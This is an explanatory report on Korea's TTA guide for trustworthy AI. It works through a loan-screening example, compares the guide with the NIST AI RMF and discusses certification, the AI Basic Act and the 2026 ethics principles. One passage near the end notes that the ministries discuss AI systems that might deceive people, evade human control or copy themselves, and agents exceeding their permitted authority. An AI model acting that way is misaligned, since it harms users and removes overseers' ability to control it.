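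For example, a woman who has returned from a career break might be refused a loan that she would repay. Five versions of the model give her scores of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The variance is 0.00004, a twentieth of the earlier applicant's, because all five versions learned from the same biased records and make the same mistake. Variance measures only how much the versions disagree, so the uncertainty counts as low and no person reviews the refusal, despite its large effect on her.

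MSIT and TTA describe a similar case in their introduction. In their account of the fatal Uber collision, the car's sensor detected the pedestrian, but the system classified the person as an obstacle it could ignore. If the system's confidence in that classification was high, a trigger based on uncertainty would not have alerted the driver.

The lender also needs other triggers for human review. In the test sample the model refused 430 people, 90 of them creditworthy. Having a person review every refusal would be the safest option and the most expensive. Reviewing a random tenth would mean checking 43 files and finding about nine wrongful refusals. The other 81 or so would stand, but the lender would learn of the problem. It could also review any refusal at the applicant's request.

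Reviewers should read the file before they see the model's score. MSIT and TTA list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the human biases that affect data collection. It is just as likely when people review a model's results. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the model.

Item 12-1c also depends on knowing the uncertainty, so a team using the 2023 checklist still needs the 2022 method of calculating it, or a better one.

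Finally, the system has to alert its operators to ethical problems (12-2a) and poor performance (12-2b). MSIT and TTA recommend automatic checks and a way for users to report problems. User reports won't reveal every kind of discrimination, because a refused applicant sees only her own result. So the lender itself has to monitor the approval rates of men and women and decide in advance how large a gap triggers an alert.

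### Requirements 14 and 15: keeping records and informing users

When someone challenges a decision months later, the lender has to reconstruct it. Under requirement 14, the team logs the system's decisions (14-1b) and how much the model contributed to each (14-1a). MSIT and TTA distinguish between decisions the model makes alone, those a person makes after reviewing its result, and those a person makes with occasional help from it. The lender should also log how often officers overrule the model and how long they spend on each file, because if they agree with it 99% of the time after reading for ten seconds, the model is effectively deciding alone.

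The team tracks where its data came from and how it changed (14-2a), monitors its sources (14-2b) and keeps a version history (14-2c). MSIT and TTA advise storing each version of the data with the model trained on it, because one is of little use for tracing a fault without the other. The team also tells the people affected about changes to the data (14-2d).

When new data arrive, the team evaluates the model again (14-2e). The lender should repeat the fairness tests along with the performance tests, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls. In the lender's test, the model was right about 670 of the 800 men and 180 of the 200 women, or 85% of everyone. Suppose that after retraining it is right about 688 men and 170 women. Overall accuracy rises to 85.8%, but accuracy for women falls from 90% to 85%.

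Requirement 15 keeps the three checks from the end of the 2022 edition, on the service's purpose (15-1a), its limits (15-1b) and whether users know they are dealing with an AI (15-2a). For the lender, the limits might include applicants with unusual incomes, for whom the model had few training examples. MSIT and TTA give Seoul's public enquiries chatbot, Seoul Talk (서울톡), as an example of clear labelling, because users are told it is an automated system both when they add it as a contact and in the chat window. They also advise services that only partly imitate a person to make clear where the AI begins. If the lender's chatbot collects the application and a loan officer takes over later, the applicant should know when that happens.

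## What a completed checklist shows and how the guide has been used

By the end of requirement 15, the lender's own staff have answered 67 questions with Yes, No or N/A. The completed form shows what the team believes about its work, but a reader needs the records behind the answers to check whether the team is right.

### What a Yes establishes

Some items are much easier to satisfy than others. In the English list that NIST published, ten of the 67 items are about whether the team has considered, examined or reviewed something, or made an effort. Item 12-1c, for example, is about whether the team has considered human intervention in uncertain decisions with large effects. The lender could discuss human review at a meeting, reject it as too expensive and still truthfully answer Yes. Many other items cover whether a measure exists, such as a defence technique or a policy. Only a few depend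 on the results of the team's actions, such as 01-2a, which is about whether the effects of a risk became smaller.

A completed checklist can also show that a procedure exists without showing that it works. Item 12-2a, for example, covers alerting operators to discrimination. The lender answers Yes because it has written a procedure for emailing the credit manager whenever the women's approval rate falls below 70% of the men's. The ratio in the test sample was 0.75, so no email is due and nobody knows whether the alert works.

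To find out, the lender could copy the test results, change 30 of the women's approvals to refusals and run the copy through its monitoring system. The women's approvals would fall from 90 to 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the ratio to 30% / 60% = 0.5. If no email arrives, or it goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the lender has a procedure but no working alert, and without the test it would still have answered Yes on the form.

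NIST's list gives no scores, weights or pass mark for the items, and its summary of the guide's contents does not mention a scoring scheme. Adding up the answers would be misleading anyway. Suppose two lenders each answer Yes to 62 items and No to five. The first has neglected items 13-2a to 13-2e, which cover the wording, placing and evaluation of explanations. The second has not checked whether its risks fell (01-2a), dealt with proxies (06-2b), chosen a measure of bias (08-1b), considered human review (12-1c) or set up an alert for discrimination (12-2a). Both score 93%, but the second lender is far more likely to refuse people unfairly.

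N/A answers make totals even less useful, since a team could mark its ten hardest items N/A and finish without any No answers. Anyone who relies on a completed checklist should ask for the reason behind each N/A and the evidence for a few of the Yes answers. Someone outside the development team should do this, because people who overlooked a problem while building the model will probably overlook it again when filling in the form.

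### The comparison with the NIST framework

The crosswalk is the most detailed comparison of the guide with a foreign framework. TTA's own researchers wrote it in consultation with NIST, and MSIT funded the work. One of the researchers, Yejin Shin, is the main editor of the general edition.

They matched the documents in both directions, listing the relevant AI RMF subcategories for each of the 67 items and the relevant items for each of the 72 subcategories. In four cases an item covered only part of a broader subcategory, so they included the link only in the first list. They give no criteria for relevance and do not grade how close each match is.

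Four items have no equivalent in the AI RMF: plotting the distribution of the training data (05-1a), collecting data with varied devices (06-1b), checking for excessive removal of features (06-2c) and examining bias from the user interface (11-1b). In the other direction, 19 subcategories have no equivalent in the guide. The AI RMF groups its subcategories under four functions:

| Function | Subcategories | With a match | Without a match | Examples without a match |
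|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (policies and responsibilities) | 19 | 15 | 4 | Keeping an inventory of AI systems, retiring them safely |
| Map (context and risks) | 18 | 13 | 5 | Risk tolerance, business value, potential benefits |
| Measure (testing and evaluation) | 22 | 16 | 6 | Environmental impact, whether the tests themselves are effective |
| Manage (responding to risks) | 13 | 9 | 4 | Whether to deploy, residual risk, monitoring of pre-trained models |

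The most serious gaps concern the decision to launch. The lender can complete all 67 items without setting its risk tolerance, recording what risk remains, or concluding that the model should go live. The gap on pre-trained models matters for any team that builds on another company's model. If the supplier updates that model, the lender's results could change even though its own data and code stay the same. The guide has items on changes to data sources and on open-source libraries, but none on updates to a supplier's model.

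TTA had little reason to exaggerate the gaps in its own guide, so its list of 19 is fairly credible. The 53 matches need more scrutiny, because 32 of them rely on a single item, and in some cases that item covers very little of the subcategory it is matched to.

For example, under subcategory MEASURE 2.6, an organisation has to evaluate a system's safety regularly and demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The only matching checklist item is 03-1b, on simulators, which the lender marked N/A, so it has no evidence to show for MEASURE 2.6.

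The match on privacy is no better. TTA's researchers link the subcategory on privacy risk to two items about choosing protected attributes. A lender could explain well why it keeps applicants' sex for fairness tests and still have no protection against a leak of their payslips. The researchers also link item 01-1a, on identifying risks, to five subcategories, but a list of known risks is little help with one of them, which is about recovering from a previously unknown risk.

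The guide is much more detailed on explanations, where eleven items correspond to a single subcategory, MEASURE 2.9. Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. The subcategory on documenting test sets and metrics has no match, but MSIT and TTA's 2022 advice on the fact sheet includes test data and results. The researchers also matched bias in source code to the AI RMF's fairness subcategory, but not bias in the user interface, which seems to belong there just as much. The counts of four and 19 therefore depend partly on judgement.

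### The TTA standard and certification

On 6 December 2023 MSIT and TTA established TTAK.KO-10.1497, a standard with 15 requirements for improving the trustworthiness of AI systems. Shin & Kim describe it as Korea's first group standard on the subject. Industry bodies issue group standards, which are separate from national and international standards. This one draws on the 2020 ethics standards and the guides from 2022 and 2023.

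The standard is voluntary too, but it is easier to use in a contract. A bank that buys a loan model can require its supplier to meet a numbered standard. A promise to follow the guide would give the bank much less assurance, because MSIT and TTA tell readers to choose the items that suit them.

TTA also runs a certification programme, Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). It uses an outside assessor, which addresses the main weakness of self-assessment, that developers judge their own work. But TTA also wrote the guide, so its certificates are not independent evidence that the guide has the right requirements.

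The criteria also vary with what TTA is certifying. Digital Today reported that TTA used the international standard ISO/IEC 38507:2022 to certify Gyeonggi Province's AI governance system, the first certificate in that category. A CAT mark alone therefore does not show that an organisation has worked through the guide's 67 items. To know what a mark covers, a buyer would need to ask which criteria TTA applied and to which version of the system.

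Companies use the certificates in their marketing. In July 2026 the telecommunications company KT announced that Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro, its 32-billion-parameter language model for business customers, had received CAT 2.0. Yun (2026) reported this under a headline about competition in AI shifting from performance to reliability. If the lender used this model to screen loans, the lender would still have to compare approval rates for men and women itself, because those rates depend on its own data, instructions and cut-off score.

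### The AI Basic Act and MSIT's guideline

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the lawyer 이광욱 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, an amended version followed on 21 July, mainly to promote AI, for example in the public sector. The Act imposed legal duties on operators of high-impact AI in some of the areas the guide covers, but it did not make the guide compulsory.

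| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| The guide, the TTA standard and CAT | Voluntary |
| AI Basic Act, Article 34, and its enforcement decree | Binding on operators of high-impact AI |
| MSIT's detailed notice under Article 34 | The minister can recommend that operators follow it |
| MSIT's guideline for operators of high-impact AI | No legal force; helps operators meet their duties |
| National AI ethics principles of August 2026 | No legal force |

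MSIT released the guideline on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026). The guideline lists the TTA guide as one of its three main sources, alongside the AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act. MSIT chose the guide because it is practical, reflects the circumstances of Korean companies and builds on the government's ethics standards. This is the guide's clearest influence on regulation, though MSIT had funded and co-published the guide.

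In the guideline, MSIT matches parts of the guide to the five main duties in Article 34. The table gives the corresponding numbers from the 2023 general edition:

| Legal duty | Matching parts of the guide |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | Risk management (01), governance (02), explaining the service's scope (15) |
| Explain results, the main criteria and the training data | Information about data (04), explaining the model (10) |
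| Protect users | Test planning (03), attacks through data (05), attacks on the model (09), safe mode and alerts (12) |
| Provide human oversight | Safe mode and alerts (12) |
| Keep documents | Traceability and change history (14) |

MSIT numbers the requirements differently. Traceability is requirement 04 in the guideline, and the other matched requirements from 04 to 12 are one number higher than in the 2023 general edition. One question, on whether the team has identified situations in which the model could be attacked, is not in that edition. MSIT may have worked from a sector edition or a later revision. A team that uses both documents should match requirements by title.

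MSIT's matches omit five requirements, including the three on bias in the data, the model and the surrounding system. The lender could therefore complete every matched part of the guide without testing whether its model treats women fairly. Such tests would still be legally relevant, because MSIT cites the EU provision on fair and representative data under the duty to protect users, and it defines risk to include harm to people's basic rights.

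A team can also answer Yes on the checklist without meeting the legal duty. The Act requires human oversight of high-impact AI, while item 12-1c requires only that the team has considered human intervention. The decree also requires the lender to publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system, along with the main points of its risk management, explanations and user protection, except for trade secrets. The guide has no item on publishing any of this.

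MSIT also wants users to be able to object to a decision. It suggests that a human expert re-examine the case or that the operator use logs to explain the grounds for the decision. The guide's nearest item, 12-2a, covers alerts about ethical problems and would not by itself give a refused applicant a second review.

For larger operators, MSIT calls for an assessment by an independent internal body or an outside organisation. Such an assessment would correct the main weakness of a self-completed checklist, but the guideline that calls for it has no legal force.

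### Who has to prove what

If the lender buys a loan model instead of developing it, and makes no major change to it, the supplier's work can count towards the first three duties in the table. The lender itself remains responsible for human oversight and record-keeping.

The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽*, discusses a case very close to the lender's. A company that further trains a general language model on its own data to make a loan-screening model has gone beyond the use the original developer planned, so it would probably count as a developer itself. If it only adds prompts and a search of its internal documents, it will more likely remain a deployer, a company that offers a service using someone else's AI.

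A deployer also has to be able to show that the supplier did the work. The supplier only has to make an effort to cooperate, so 이근우 advises securing the right to the supplier's documents in the contract. A completed TTA checklist could be one of those documents, but the lender would also need the test results and risk records, because a Yes proves little on its own.

Having a loan officer make the final decision may not free the lender from the duties. An AI system counts as high-impact only if it operates in a listed area, such as loan screening, and its effect is serious enough, which depends partly on how much people actually intervene. In another column, 이근우 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, warns that a person's name on the approval line is a weak defence if that person simply copies the AI's ranking. The lender's logs of how often officers overrule the model would therefore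 be important evidence.

The government has promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. 이근우 points out that the duties still apply during this period.

Companies are still unsure how to apply the law. By September 2026 MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them on transparency, as 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the lack of clarity about who bears which duties. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, also reported criticism that the law lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident. These enquiries and criticisms concern the Act, so they show little about how companies view the guide.

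The government had already begun revising its guidelines on high-impact AI in September, including the one on operators' duties. It aims to publish the revised guidelines in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The revisions may change how the guidelines match the TTA guide.

### The 2026 ethics principles

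The guide is based on the 2020 standards, so the new national AI ethics principles also matter for it. The Korean ministries issued these principles on 21 August 2026 under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act. They set out three values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

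In the chapter on the principles' status, the ministries write that ethics standards and guidelines in every field should build on the new principles. They do not mention the 2020 standards there or formally repeal them, but the new principles in practice replace those standards as the starting point for any future edition of the guide.

Much of the guide would still fit the new principles, which include close counterparts to all four of the 2020 requirements behind the 2022 edition. A revision would have more to add on privacy and reliability. Under the reliability principle, developers and operators should set a minimum performance level for the system's purpose and keep the system from falling below it. The guide has an item on detecting poor performance (12-2b), but none on deciding how good the system must be before launch.

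The same principle covers keeping an AI system within its permitted authority, including its access to other systems and information. In their notes on safety, the ministries also discuss systems that might deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. None of the 67 items directly addresses these risks, which matter little for a model that only scores loan applications but much more for an AI agent that can open customer accounts or transfer money.

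The ministries plan to publish a self-check list for the new principles. Unless they coordinate it with TTA, developers could face two government-backed checklists on many of the same subjects.

### Evidence from companies and researchers

The standard, the crosswalk, the certification programme and MSIT's guideline show that the guide has influenced Korean policy. They are weak evidence of its quality, because MSIT or TTA was responsible for each. KT's announcement adds little, since a company has an interest in publicising its own certificate.

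In a more independent example, Korean engineers cite the TTA standard in research on AI models that support operators in nuclear power plant control rooms, along with academic studies and an ISO/IEC report on testing. Conventional methods of checking software are difficult to apply to these models because they are complex, lack full specifications and do not always behave the same way. The engineers expect that evaluating the models against a set of verification requirements will help to show whether they are reliable. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the standard made a model safer.

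There appears to be no published study of whether using the guide makes products safer or fairer, and no survey of how many companies use it. A public count of CAT certificates is also hard to find. A useful study would follow similar products, some built with the guide and some without, and compare their wrongful refusals, security failures or complaints after launch. It would also have to account for differences between the teams, because developers who volunteer for a 67-item checklist are probably already more careful than average.
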